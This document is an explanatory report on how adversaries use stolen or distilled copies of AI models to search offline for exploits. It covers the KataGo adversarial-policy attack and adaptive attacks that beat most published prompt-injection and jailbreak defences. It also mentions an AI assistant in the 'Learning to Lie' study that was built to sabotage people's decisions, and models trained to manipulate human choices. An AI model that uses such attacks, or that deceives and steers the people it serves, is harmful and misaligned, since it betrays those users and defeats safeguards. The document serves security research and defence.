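In December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 of RAND's five levels. According to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, the Financial Times relied on two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not confirm the report. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) explains that a company at this level can withstand conventional cyberattacks, but not espionage by the most capable states. Anthropic responded that countering such states required more investment, and OpenAI said it used several layers of protection. Neither company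 disputed the rating in the responses ProtoThema reports. Still, the rating measures how easily a state could steal the weights, and doesn't show that one has.

#### Imitated models

An adversary can also train its own model on another model's answers, a method called distillation. Developers use it legitimately to make smaller versions of their own models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models without permission (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax. By September, according to Qubit's *Anthropic* (2026), the company had attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone.

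The US government made similar accusations in NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which names six Chinese companies and puts the total at billions of tokens since late 2024. These figures come from a competitor of the accused companies and a rival government, so neither source is neutral. But Anthropic gives some of its reasons, such as account data that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

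A provider can observe this copying, unlike the search that may follow it, and can therefore catch the adversary while it is still making the copy. Anthropic describes accounts that shared payment methods and sent synchronized requests, and Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists round-the-clock use as another sign. But Anthropic found that new accounts replaced the ones it banned, and that a single reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Limits per account do little against such a network, because 100 attempts on each of 20,000 accounts still add up to two million.

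The companies accused of distilling Claude wanted to build competing products. A model can imitate Claude's skills well enough for that without sharing its mistakes, which are what matter to someone planning an attack. A distilled model may therefore be a poor substitute for Claude in an attacker's offline search.

### Making a copy go stale

A copy is useful as long as the real agent behaves the same way. In *On Adaptive Decision-Based Attacks and Defenses*, Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues (2024) observe that developers usually freeze a model after testing it, so that further training can't introduce new errors. This is sensible, but it gives attackers a fixed target. They recommend that defences watch for suspicious series of queries, sometimes refuse or mislead the sender, and adapt as attackers adapt. The advice to keep changing is the part that helps against offline search.

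Tsingenopoulos and colleagues also argue that an opponent can exploit any defender who follows a fixed policy. This is too strong as a general rule, since the customs boat could publish fixed odds for its patrols without any loss. An opponent can exploit a fixed policy only if the policy has a weakness that the opponent can find.

#### Updating

An update protects the agent only if it comes before the search ends. Suppose a user changes an eight-letter password 90 days after someone steals the file. A thief who needs 242 days for the full search has a 37% chance (90/242) of having found the password by then. A thief who needs 21 seconds will have found it on the first day.

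NIST tells sites not to make users change their passwords at regular intervals, but requires them to force a change if there is evidence of theft. This spares users a lot of trouble and works when the site discovers the theft quickly, but it is much weaker against a careful thief. According to RAND, most advanced groups that break into computer systems, such as state hackers, go undiscovered for years.

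For AI models, an update may not help for long even if it comes in time. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anyone who can query the updated model can start copying it again. Updating the weights is also expensive, since training a leading model costs tens of millions of dollars or more. The company that uses an agent can change the agent's instructions for much less, but an attack that doesn't depend on the instructions will still work.

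Some copies never go out of date. ProtoThema describes the concern that foreign intelligence services already collect encrypted messages they can't yet read ("harvest now, decrypt later"). Switching to a better cipher later doesn't protect the messages they already have. In December 2026, the US National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies threatened the security of encryption, although US officials said the risk was neither immediate nor widespread. A search that is too hard today may therefore become feasible while the copy is still worth searching.

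Providers can also spoil an imitation while the adversary is making it. The NSA, CISA and the FBI recommend subtly altering the answers that suspected copiers receive. Help Net Security's examples include limiting how much reasoning the answers contain and quietly switching the customer to a weaker model. However, the agencies note that copiers run quality checks to detect such countermeasures. If the provider wrongly suspects an honest customer, that customer also unknowingly pays for worse answers.

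#### Secrets for each deployment

A company can give its own agent a secret that the adversary's copy lacks. NIST recommends a similar defense for stored passwords. After hashing a password, the site processes the result again with a secret key, which it keeps apart from the password file and preferably in special hardware. As long as the key stays secret, a thief who steals only the file has no practical way to check guesses, no matter how fast they can make them.

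This works because the right answer depends completely on the key. A secret in an AI agent's instructions is usually much less effective. In habryka's formula, the secret is part of u, and the adversary wants a message c that works for every u. The adversary can look for one by testing each message on the copy with 100 sets of made-up instructions. A message that worked with only 90% of such instructions would have less than a 1 in 30,000 chance of passing all 100 tests. A message that passes will therefore probably work on the real agent too, provided the agent's instructions resemble the made-up ones.

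The secret protects more if it is kept outside the model. Suppose a company's payment system accepts a payment only with a code that a separate device calculates from the amount, the recipient and a secret key. Neither a perfect copy of the model nor the real model can calculate that code, even if a hidden message has deceived the real model. But if the device issues a code whenever the agent asks, the hidden message only has to make the agent ask. The device must therefore make its own check, such as showing the payment to a person and waiting for approval.

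#### Diversity

Password files also show the value of making targets differ from one another. NIST requires sites to add a salt, a random value of at least 32 bits, to each password before hashing it, so that two users with the same password have different hashes. The salt isn't secret, and the site stores it next to the hash.

Suppose a thief steals a million hashes of random eight-letter passwords and can compute 10^4 hashes a second. Without salts, the thief can compare each computed hash with the whole file and expect the first match after about 200,000 guesses, or 21 seconds. With a different salt for each user, each computed hash tests only one account, so finding a given password takes up to 242 days.

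Agents that run on the same model with similar instructions are like unsalted passwords, because one search can produce an attack that works on many of them. Suppose it costs $10,000 to find a working attack and each success brings in $500. Attacking a single company would lose money, but if 1,000 companies use the same agent, the same attack could bring in $500,000. If every company's agent differed enough to require a separate search, none would be worth attacking.

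Diversity is harder to achieve with agents than with passwords. Adding a salt to a password changes its hash completely, but two agents with different names and instructions may still fall for the same message. Using different underlying models costs more because someone has to test and repair each one, and some will be weaker than the best one available. Diversity also protects the group more than any one member. If a bank's agent can move millions of dollars, a $10,000 search is worthwhile for an attacker even if no other company uses a similar agent.

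## Whether heavy search finds an exploit

Offline search helps an adversary only if an exploit exists, meaning that p, the fraction of possible inputs that are exploits, is greater than 0. An adversary who tries inputs at random needs about 1/p tries on average. If p is 2^-20, that is about a million tries, which someone with a copy of the agent may well be able to make. If p is 2^-80, it is about 10^24 tries, which would take about 38 million years at a billion tries a second.

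A failed search sets only an upper limit on p, the chance that a single try succeeds. If n random tries all fail, p is probably below 3/n, because a higher p would produce at least one success at least about 95% of the time. The 6,000 failed attacks that Simon Willison wrote about would probably put p below 1 in 2,000 if they had been random and independent. Even then, an adversary with a million tries could expect up to 500 successes.

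### Why guided search needs fewer tries

These figures assume that a failed try gives no hint about what to try next. Suppose an exploit works only if 20 yes-or-no choices are all right, so one combination in 2^20 works. If all the wrong combinations fail the same way, the adversary can only try combinations one by one. But if the agent's reaction shows how many choices are right, the adversary can start anywhere, change one choice at a time and keep each change that raises the count. This takes at most 21 tries instead of about a million.

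Password hashes give no such hints. A guess with 14 of 15 letters right produces a hash that looks as wrong as any other, so a thief can't tell that the guess was close. Most agents reveal more than this. For example, a clerk who turns down a false invoice may explain what was missing. An adversary with a copy of a computer program may learn even more by reading the probability of each action. It could then see that a change had raised the chance of a harmful action from one in a million to one in 100,000, long before the action happened.

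Guided search can also get stuck when every small change makes an attack worse but a large change would make it work. Whether search succeeds therefore depends on how the agent reacts to inputs that almost work, as well as on p.

### The attack on KataGo

The most thorough test of guided search against a very capable agent comes from the board game Go. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to control more of the board. A player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by occupying every empty point next to it. Computer programs have been stronger than the best human players since about 2016.

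In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They expected it to be unusually hard to exploit because it played far better than any human and had learned by defending itself against an opponent. KataGo combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, with a search that examines how those moves might turn out. The number of positions it examines before each move (its "visits") determines how strong it is.

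The researchers could show KataGo's network any position and see how likely it was to play each move, but they didn't use the network's weights. The network was frozen, so it couldn't learn from its defeats. During a game, their adversary program could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

Go programs usually learn by playing against themselves. The adversary instead played against a frozen copy of KataGo and trained only on its own moves, so it learned to beat KataGo without imitating it. When it planned ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. This simulation was imperfect because it left out KataGo's search. Including that search would have multiplied the computation by the number of visits in it.

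An adversary that loses every game learns very little about how to win, so the researchers started it against an early, weak version of KataGo and moved it to a stronger version once it was winning more than half of its games. After the adversary reached the strongest version, they increased KataGo's search in steps, up to 131,072 visits per move.

The first adversary used 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's training, and won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search. It led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game when the scoring rules for computer Go favoured the adversary. After the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, this adversary lost all 1,000 games against it.

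They repeated the search against the patched program and found a more serious weakness. The second adversary took about 14% of KataGo's training compute, and it also beat KataGo without the patch:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games played | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. At ten million, it takes more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

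The adversary wins by luring KataGo into building a large ring of connected stones. KataGo's network rates such a ring as almost impossible to capture, so KataGo doesn't defend it while the adversary slowly surrounds it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often lowers that estimate only one move before it loses the ring.

The adversary beat KataGo by exploiting a particular flaw rather than by being better at Go. Wang and colleagues showed this by having people play against the adversary, which lost even to amateurs because it had learned almost nothing about Go except how to beat KataGo.

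The adversary trained for about a million games. Someone who placed stones at random would practically never beat KataGo, so a million random games would not have exposed the weakness. It hadn't turned up in ordinary use either, although many enthusiasts and professionals had played against KataGo since 2019.

Other superhuman Go programs shared KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but Gleave, McLean and colleagues point out in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023) that the best human players would struggle to win even 1% of games against such programs.

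People can use the method too. Kellin Pelrine, an amateur player and one of the researchers, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, without help from a computer. He also won after giving it a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. Other players have since beaten several other leading programs the same way. The heavy search was therefore needed only once, and anyone who watched the result could repeat it.

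### Defended Go programs

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games (0.08%) from positions with the attack under way. By May 2023, the old adversary won none of 50 games against the retrained KataGo, even when KataGo used only 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against this new version, and the adversary won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, still by surrounding a ring of KataGo's stones.

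Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was KataGo's own training on attack positions, which had continued and grown. For the second, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. For the third, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a different type, a vision transformer, in case the old design was causing the weakness. They then trained new attackers against each defended program:

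| Defence | Defended program's visits per move | Attacker's training compute as a share of the defended program's | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on attack positions | 4,096 | 9% | 75% |
| Training on attack positions | 65,536 | 9% | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 4,096 | 26% | 59% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 26% | 42% |
| New type of network | 65,536 | 467% | 78% |

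The paper's introduction gives higher win rates against the first two defences, 92% and 90%, but not how much the defended programs searched. The 467% in the last row is high because the researchers trained the new network only briefly and the figure includes the compute used to train the original adversary. Adapting that adversary to the new network took less compute than training the network.

Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the ring. An amateur could have defeated all of these by capturing the few enemy stones inside the ring before the ring itself was in danger. One attacker instead got a December 2023 version of KataGo to give away two stones needlessly, which later let the attacker revive a dead group. It won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits, which is enough search for superhuman play.

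The defences did make attacks harder. After each of the nine rounds, the defended program beat the attacker it had just trained against more than 95% of the time, as long as it could search a little. Tseng and colleagues also trained an attacker that had not taken part in those rounds. It won 81% of games against the final program at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. In the nine rounds, finding new attacks used 18 times as much computing power as defending against them. Tseng and colleagues therefore think it may be possible to protect a Go program fully by training it against enough different attacks. Wang and colleagues had also thought it plausible that, after much more training of this kind, attacks would take too much computing power.

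This protection made the program worse at ordinary Go. After the nine rounds, it lost 66% of its games against the undefended KataGo from 2022 when both used 4,096 visits.

The 2022 attack is still a standard example. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) cites it and describes MADRID, a method that takes less computation and looks for situations in which an agent fails without first training an attacker. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) studies defences for other agents that learn by trial and error. It tested six defences against the same 432 attackers, which differed only in their training settings, and found little overlap between the strongest 5% of attackers against each defence. An attacker who has beaten one defence may therefore have to search again to beat the next, and testing a defence against one attacker may miss others that would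 beat it.

### Defences for language models

A test with a fixed list of old attacks measures whether a defence stops those attacks. An adversary that can simulate the agent would instead look for attacks that beat the agent's own defence. Researchers call this an adaptive attack, which *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines as one constructed after the defence has been completely specified.

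*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences for language models against adaptive attacks. Some were meant to stop prompt injection, and others to stop users from getting harmful answers. They relied on carefully worded instructions, extra training, filters that look for suspicious text, or a secret check. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates close to zero.

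The researchers used each paper's own test where they could and added some others. For each defence, they chose the search method they thought most likely to work and gave it plenty of computing power. They also held an online contest with more than 500 participants. They checked the successful attacks by hand because automatic graders make mistakes.

Attacks now succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Against two defences based on instructions, the success rate rose from as low as 1% with fixed attacks to over 95%. Against one based on extra training, it rose from 2% to 96%. The most resistant of the four filters still let through 71% of attacks. On some of the tests, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants as a group succeeded every time.

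Secrecy added little protection to one of the defences with a secret check. Attackers who knew nothing about the defence succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 95% for attackers who knew exactly how it worked. Even without knowledge of the check, ordinary search found ways to avoid it by chance.

Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could fail and deliberately didn't limit the attacker's computing power, so these percentages don't measure how hard the attacks were to find. They do point out that a defence that a cluster of ordinary chips can break in a day doesn't offer the kind of security that cryptography does. The percentages also don't show which defence is best, because the tests differed.

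None of the 12 defences limits what a deceived agent can do, as CaMeL does. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested Progent, a system that does this by controlling the agent's actions from outside the language model. Ordinary attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time and adaptive attacks 2.6%. Without the defence, attacks had succeeded 58% of the time on tasks in a messaging app. The result fits the view that limiting an agent's actions is more secure than trying to make a model recognise deception. But it comes from a single type of handwritten attack on one weak model, and the paper warns that the low figure may be due as much to the attack being weak as to the defence being strong.

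### A guarantee within a stated range

For some defences, mathematicians can prove that no exploit exists within certain limits. The best-known example is randomised smoothing, which gives a picture the label that a classifier most often assigns to many noisy copies of it.

Measure the distance between two pictures by squaring the change in each pixel value (on a scale from 0 to 1), adding up the squares and taking the square root. When an attacker alters a picture slightly, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves by the same small distance. The new cloud still overlaps heavily with the old one, so a label that had won by a large majority still wins. In 2019, Jeremy Cohen and colleagues proved that the label can't change as long as the attacker moves the picture by less than

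R = σ × Φ^-1(s),

where σ is the strength of the noise, s is the share of noisy copies that get the winning label (which must be more than half), and Φ^-1 is the inverse of the normal distribution function. If σ is 0.5 and 84% of copies agree, R is about 0.5. If 99% agree, R is about 1.16. The program has to estimate s from a sample, so there is a small chance of error, which its designers can make as low as they like by taking more copies.

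Within this range, p is 0. Even an attacker with a perfect copy of the program and unlimited time and computing power will find no exploit there, because the guarantee covers every altered picture in the range.

The range is narrow, however. A distance of 0.5 lets an attacker change one pixel value by half its scale, or all 150,000 values in a typical small picture by about a thousandth each. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR.AI, gives figures for DensePure, one of the leading methods of 2022. On a standard set of photographs, DensePure gave a correct label with a guarantee for 77.8% of pictures within a small range, and for 54.6% within a range three times as wide. Even the wider range included only changes too small for people to see.

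DensePure also labelled only 84% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 91.0% for the best unprotected program. The guarantee doesn't cover rotating a picture, putting a sticker on an object or photographing it from an odd angle, all of which an attacker outside a laboratory can do. For an agent that reads email, it isn't clear what would count as a small change, because adding the word "not" changes very little of the text but may reverse its meaning.

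### Longer reasoning as a defence

Some language models reason in writing before they answer, and they can spend more or less computing power on this. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether longer reasoning protects such models from attacks. The study used OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, without training them to resist the attacks.

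Longer reasoning helped when it was clear what the model ought to do. In one test, the model had to use a web page to answer a question, but the page contained hidden instructions to reply with a particular word instead. As reasoning time grew, the attacks' success rate fell to zero in most versions of the test. In arithmetic tests, attackers with more resources succeeded more often, but for any fixed amount of resources, their success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer.

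Longer reasoning didn't help when the rules were vague, because a model can't reason its way to a limit that its rules don't contain. An automated attacker seeking information that could be misused usually found an acceptable-sounding way to ask within a few tries, however long the model reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues argue that many of the model's answers broke no rule, because the same information has harmless uses. That is a fair defence of the model's reasoning, but the adversary still gets the information.

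Forty human testers also tried to make o1-preview break OpenAI's content rules, without knowing how long the model was reasoning. On average, they needed 11.0 attempts at the lowest of five reasoning levels, about 16 at each of the middle three, and 22.6 at the highest. If each attempt was equally likely to work, going from the lowest level to the highest cut the chance of success per attempt from about 9% to about 4%. This helps against someone who gets two or three tries, but an adversary with 100 independent tries on a copy would still succeed about 99% of the time.

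Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, later confirmed the benefit for smaller, public models. But they also found that longer reasoning consistently made models less robust if the attacker could read the reasoning. This is probably because a model that writes more has more chances to reveal something it should keep secret. The finding applies to an adversary that runs its own copy of a model, since it can read everything the copy writes.

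*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that longer reasoning helps most in models that are already robust and little in those that aren't. It therefore recommends first training a model on examples of attacks, even briefly. More search, KataGo's equivalent of longer reasoning, had a similarly limited effect. Increasing it from 4,096 to ten million visits reduced the adversary's win rate only from 97.3% to 72%.

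### When an exploit must exist

In its essay, FAR.AI says it knows of no machine-learning system that does anything difficult and has ever withstood an attacker with ample resources. It divides defences into those that attackers have broken and those that nobody has yet tried hard to break. The Go and language-model experiments fit this description well. But the second category makes the claim hard to refute, because anyone can say that a surviving defence hasn't been attacked hard enough. FAR.AI estimates a 35% chance that nobody ever solves the problem, in the modest sense that attackers can no longer cause catastrophes.

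A run of successful attacks justifies a strong suspicion that similar systems, such as the next Go program with the same kind of training, have a weakness too. It doesn't prove that every possible agent has one. A program for noughts and crosses can play perfectly, and a programmer can confirm this by checking every possible game. Against that program, p is 0 even for an adversary that can predict all its moves.

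Go also has a perfect strategy, because it is a finite game without luck or hidden information. Wang and colleagues argue that KataGo must nevertheless have weak spots, since nobody can compute perfect play in a game with about 10^172 possible positions. Their argument is convincing, though it isn't a proof, and it doesn't show how serious the weak spots are. A weak spot could mean that the program sometimes loses by half a point to a far stronger opponent, or that it loses a ring of stones to an amateur, and only the second makes it easy to attack.

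In other cases, an exploit certainly exists but search can't find it. For example, a thief may know that exactly one string of 15 random letters opens an account, but knowing this doesn't help the thief find the string.

The clearest case in which an exploit must exist, with or without search, is when an adversary can exactly copy an input that the agent has to act on. Suppose a clerk has to pay invoices on the strength of an email alone, and a fraudster can write exactly the email that a real supplier would send. Any rule the clerk follows gives the same result for both emails, so a clerk who pays real suppliers also pays the fraudster. Neither more careful thought nor training on a million earlier frauds would help.

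Unlike the clerk, KataGo had all the information it needed to see that the ring was in danger, and amateurs saw the danger from the same board. Better training could in principle remove that kind of flaw. The clerk's problem goes away only if the firm changes what the clerk relies on, for example by requiring a delivery note from its own warehouse.

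## How accurate the adversary's model must be

The researchers who attacked KataGo could query the same network they wanted to beat. An adversary facing a person, or a program it can't copy, has to use a surrogate model that is sometimes wrong. How often it can afford to be wrong depends on what a mistake costs. If acting on a correct prediction gains the adversary G and acting on a wrong one loses it L, acting pays when the model's accuracy is above

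L / (G + L).

In matching pennies, G and L are both 1, so any accuracy above 50% is enough. In the joint venture with the password, the partner needs 91.7% accuracy because a wrong guess leads to prison.

### Two boxes and a fairly good predictor

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a seller who can profit from a prediction that is right only 75% of the time. She offers a buyer two closed boxes for $1 each, and he may buy one or neither. The day before, she predicted what he would do and put $3 in each box she expected him not to buy. The buyer and seller both know how accurate she is.

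Whichever box the buyer takes, it contains money only if the seller was wrong about him. That happens 25% of the time, so the box is worth 0.25 × $3 = $0.75 on average. He pays $1 for it and loses $0.25. If her accuracy is a, she earns

1 − 3(1 − a) = 3a − 2

dollars per sale on average, which is positive when a is above two thirds. The general rule gives the same answer, since she gains $1 when she is right and loses $2 when she is wrong.

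A buyer who follows causal decision theory accepts this offer because his choice can't change what is already in the boxes. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities he gives to her having predicted box 1 and box 2, and p₀ the probability that she predicted he would buy nothing. Box 1 then contains money with probability p₀ + p₂, and box 2 with probability p₀ + p₁. These add up to 1 + p₀, so the larger is at least ½. He expects to gain at least ½ × $3 − $1 = $0.50 by buying the corresponding box, so he buys it. After paying, he can treat his choice as evidence of what she predicted, and he now gives a 75% probability to the box being empty.

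The seller can profit with much less accuracy if she changes the prize. Suppose she is right 60% of the time. Any prize above $2 still looks like a gain to the buyer, who thinks at least one of the boxes has even odds or better of containing it. Any prize below $2.50 leaves her a profit, because she pays it out only 40% of the time. At 51% accuracy, the prize has to be between $2 and about $2.04, and she earns at most a cent or two per sale. Better prediction raises her profit, but any accuracy above chance is enough to make one. People are usually predictable enough to give an opponent that edge. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program that had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds of rock-paper-scissors against people and won 61% more often than it lost.

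A seller with low average accuracy can also profit if she waits for the days when she predicts well. Suppose she is right 80% of the time on a quarter of days, which she can recognise, and about 53% of the time on the others. Her overall accuracy is 60%, and with a $3 prize she would lose $0.20 per sale on average if she sold every day. If she sells only on the days when she is 80% accurate, she earns $0.40 per sale on average.

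In a second version of the game, the buyer is certain to lose money. On Monday, after making her prediction, the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. The buyer knows that he will buy a box on Tuesday and expects to lose $0.25 on it, so he pays. He could have refused both offers and kept all his money. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes a similar trap that an adversary could use on the same agent repeatedly, because the agent ignores the role of the adversary's model when it values the bet.

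#### How the buyer can escape

The buyer's simplest escape is to decline, which secures his guaranteed minimum of zero. Evidential decision theory values an act by what one should expect after learning that one has done it. It recommends declining because, by that measure, buying each box is worth −$0.25. A defender of causal decision theory could instead have the buyer follow whatever plan he would have committed to on Monday. This avoids paying the $0.20, but it doesn't help when there is a single offer and no earlier chance to plan.

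The buyer could also toss a coin to choose a box. If the seller can't predict how the coin will land and has filled at least one box, he finds the $3 at least half the time and gains $0.50 or more on average. However, causal decision theory never gives him a positive reason to toss, since it lets him do so only when both boxes look equally good. The seller can also adapt. She may predict that he will toss a coin and leave both boxes empty. If he foresees this, he buys neither box and loses nothing. Or she can watch him and remove the money if she sees a coin. A buyer who expects this never tosses one and has to choose without one, as before. So tossing a coin protects him only if he can also hide that he is doing it.

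A third reply is that the buyer may have no good reason to settle on a single estimate of what the seller predicted. He could consider several, including one on which box 1 is probably empty and one on which box 2 is, and judge each box by the estimate that is worst for it. He would then decline both, and he could still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, as causal decision theorists want. But many theorists consider it irrational to turn down two bets when at least one of them must win. Oesterheld and Conitzer still name this as one way to repair causal decision theory, which they think can't survive in its orthodox form.

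The buyer can stay secure because it knows all the terms and may walk away. It can protect itself even from a perfect predictor by choosing the option with the best worst-case outcome, but a mediocre predictor can exploit it if its decision rule makes it accept. Real targets often don't know the terms, or even that they are in a contest.

### Steering people with a learned model

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, tested whether an adversary can steer people using an imperfect model of them. They first trained a recurrent neural network, which keeps a running summary of past events, to predict people's choices in a simple task. The training data came from people who had done the task without an adversary. They then trained a second program, the adversary, against this network, because training it on people would have taken far too long.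 Finally, they tested the adversary on new volunteers recruited online.

| Task | People used to train the model | People the adversary faced | Result | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two squares | 484 | 157 | 70% of choices went to the target square | 50% if people chose both equally |
| Press a key or hold back | 770 | 139 | 11.7 errors per person | 9.5 errors with a random order |
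| Invest money with a partner | 232 | 209 | The adversary earned significantly more | A partner who repaid at random |

In the first task, people chose between two squares 100 times and saw a smiling face whenever their choice earned a reward. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would give a reward. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it couldn't simply reward people every time they chose the target, the square it wanted them to choose. Instead, it made the target's rewards available when people were likely to choose it and used up the other square's rewards when people were unlikely to choose that one.

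The effect on people's preferences is clear, but it may not have cost them any money. Someone who always chose the same square would have earned 25 rewards whichever square it was. Each reward was worth only one cent, so people had little reason to think hard about what was going on.

In the second task, people had to press the space bar when they saw a common symbol but not when they saw a rare one. The adversary could change only the order of the 350 symbols. It fixed the order without seeing anyone's responses, and put more of the rare symbols towards the end, where people made more mistakes. This added about two errors per person. Dezfouli and colleagues point out that the task gives an adversary very little to manipulate, but an attacker who needs one particular mistake would gain almost nothing from such a small increase.

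The investment task comes closest to an exploit in the sense of making someone act against their own aims. In each of ten rounds, a person received 20 units and could send some to a partner, played by the adversary. The experimenter tripled whatever the person sent, and the adversary decided how much to send back. A person who kept everything was sure of 200 units. The adversary repaid generously at first to build trust, then repaid less and less, and returned nothing in the last round.

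The researchers trained another version to equalize both sides' earnings, and it narrowed the gap in tests on 155 people. For instance, if a person sent 10 units, it returned about 30% of the resulting 30, which left each side with roughly 20. So the same kind of model can also help a cooperative partner. *Adversarial Testing in LLMs* (2025) has since used versions of the first and third tasks to look for similar weaknesses in language models.

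#### What the learned model added

The 70% is higher than equal choice would give, so the adversary worked, but this doesn't show that it needed a learned model of people. *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) introduced the task with the two squares and launched a competition to find the best way of steering people in it. One entry, RaCaS, used a rule its designers wrote by hand after noticing that people liked to feel they had worked out the pattern. It paid out on the target square at regular, slowly growing intervals, and made the pattern less predictable for a while whenever someone switched. According to *Behind RaCaS*, an account by its designers, people chose the target 69.8% of the time.

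That is practically the same result as the neural network's. The two figures come from different groups of volunteers, so the comparison could have missed a small advantage for either method. But an adversary with one good idea about people in general seems to have done about as well as one that trained on hundreds of records.

*Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models*, by the competition's organisers, instead reports that mathematical models of choice were the most successful way to shape behaviour in the task. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem claim in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* that their algorithm beat all other contenders, which is hard to reconcile with the organisers' report. The two papers may be comparing different sets of entries, because the competition had one track for schedules fixed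 in advance and another for schedules that adapted to each person.

In another experiment, a learned model did make the attack more damaging. *Learning to Lie* (2025) gave 25 teams of people an AI assistant that behaved well for ten rounds and then tried to damage their decisions for fifteen. The assistant used a model learned from data against 13 teams, whose scores fell significantly below the level predicted from the first ten rounds. It used a hand-built model of how people think against the other 12, whose scores also fell, but by an amount that chance could explain (p = 0.12). The difference between the two attacks was significant, though the experiment was small.

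People also differ widely around these averages. George, Iyer and colleagues, in *Attractor Inversion*, studied the two-squares task and the key-press task using very small networks whose workings they could inspect. They classed 36% of people as resistant to the adversary. How people behaved before the manipulation predicted how strongly it would affect them, with a correlation of −0.60. That leaves most of the variation unexplained, but it would help an adversary that can choose its victims.

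### Modelling one particular person

An adversary that can't choose its victim needs a model of that particular person. Language models have made such models easy to build. In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed about 1,000 Americans for two hours each, then gave a language model each transcript and had it answer surveys as that person. On a standard social survey, the simulated answers matched the real ones 85% as well as people matched their own answers two weeks later.

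*Twin-2K-500* (2025) did something similar with more than 2,000 people who had answered over 500 questions. Its simulated "digital twins" were 71.7% accurate on average across 17 tasks, which was 87.7% of the accuracy the people achieved when they answered again. This implies people reproduced about 82% of their own answers. Even a very good twin built from old answers would be unlikely to exceed that figure, because it has no information about what changed in the person's mind since then.

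These ratios make the twins look like close copies, but much of the accuracy comes from facts that are true of almost everyone. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compared twins with simpler methods, using a measure that gives partial credit for answers close to the right one:

| What the prediction used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random answers | 0.629 |
| Demographic facts only | 0.746 |
| Everything known about the person | 0.748 |

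Adding all the other information about a person raised accuracy by 0.002, too little to distinguish from chance. The paper suggests the twins may mostly be applying stereotypes about people of a certain age, sex and background. An adversary with such a twin can predict what people like its victim would do, but will be wrong where the victim differs from them.

More specific data seems to help. *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness* (2026) built twins of 301 young adult smokers and predicted how each would rate messages. The twins had each person's earlier ratings, and their predictions captured differences between individuals instead of clustering around the average. A fraudster trying to predict how a clerk will treat an invoice should therefore learn more from the clerk's old emails about invoices than from the clerk's views on politics and religion. But rating a message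 as effective isn't the same as acting on it, and nobody has tested these twins in a real attempt to change behaviour.

### Persuading many people and controlling one

So far, personalised persuasion doesn't seem to work far better than persuasion aimed at everyone, as it should if detailed models of individuals gave an adversary much more power over them. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 people. Extra training for persuasion made the models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. The researchers expect the persuasive power of current and near-future AI to come more from these methods than from personalisation or larger models. The methods worked by getting the models to produce more information, but also made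 it less accurate.

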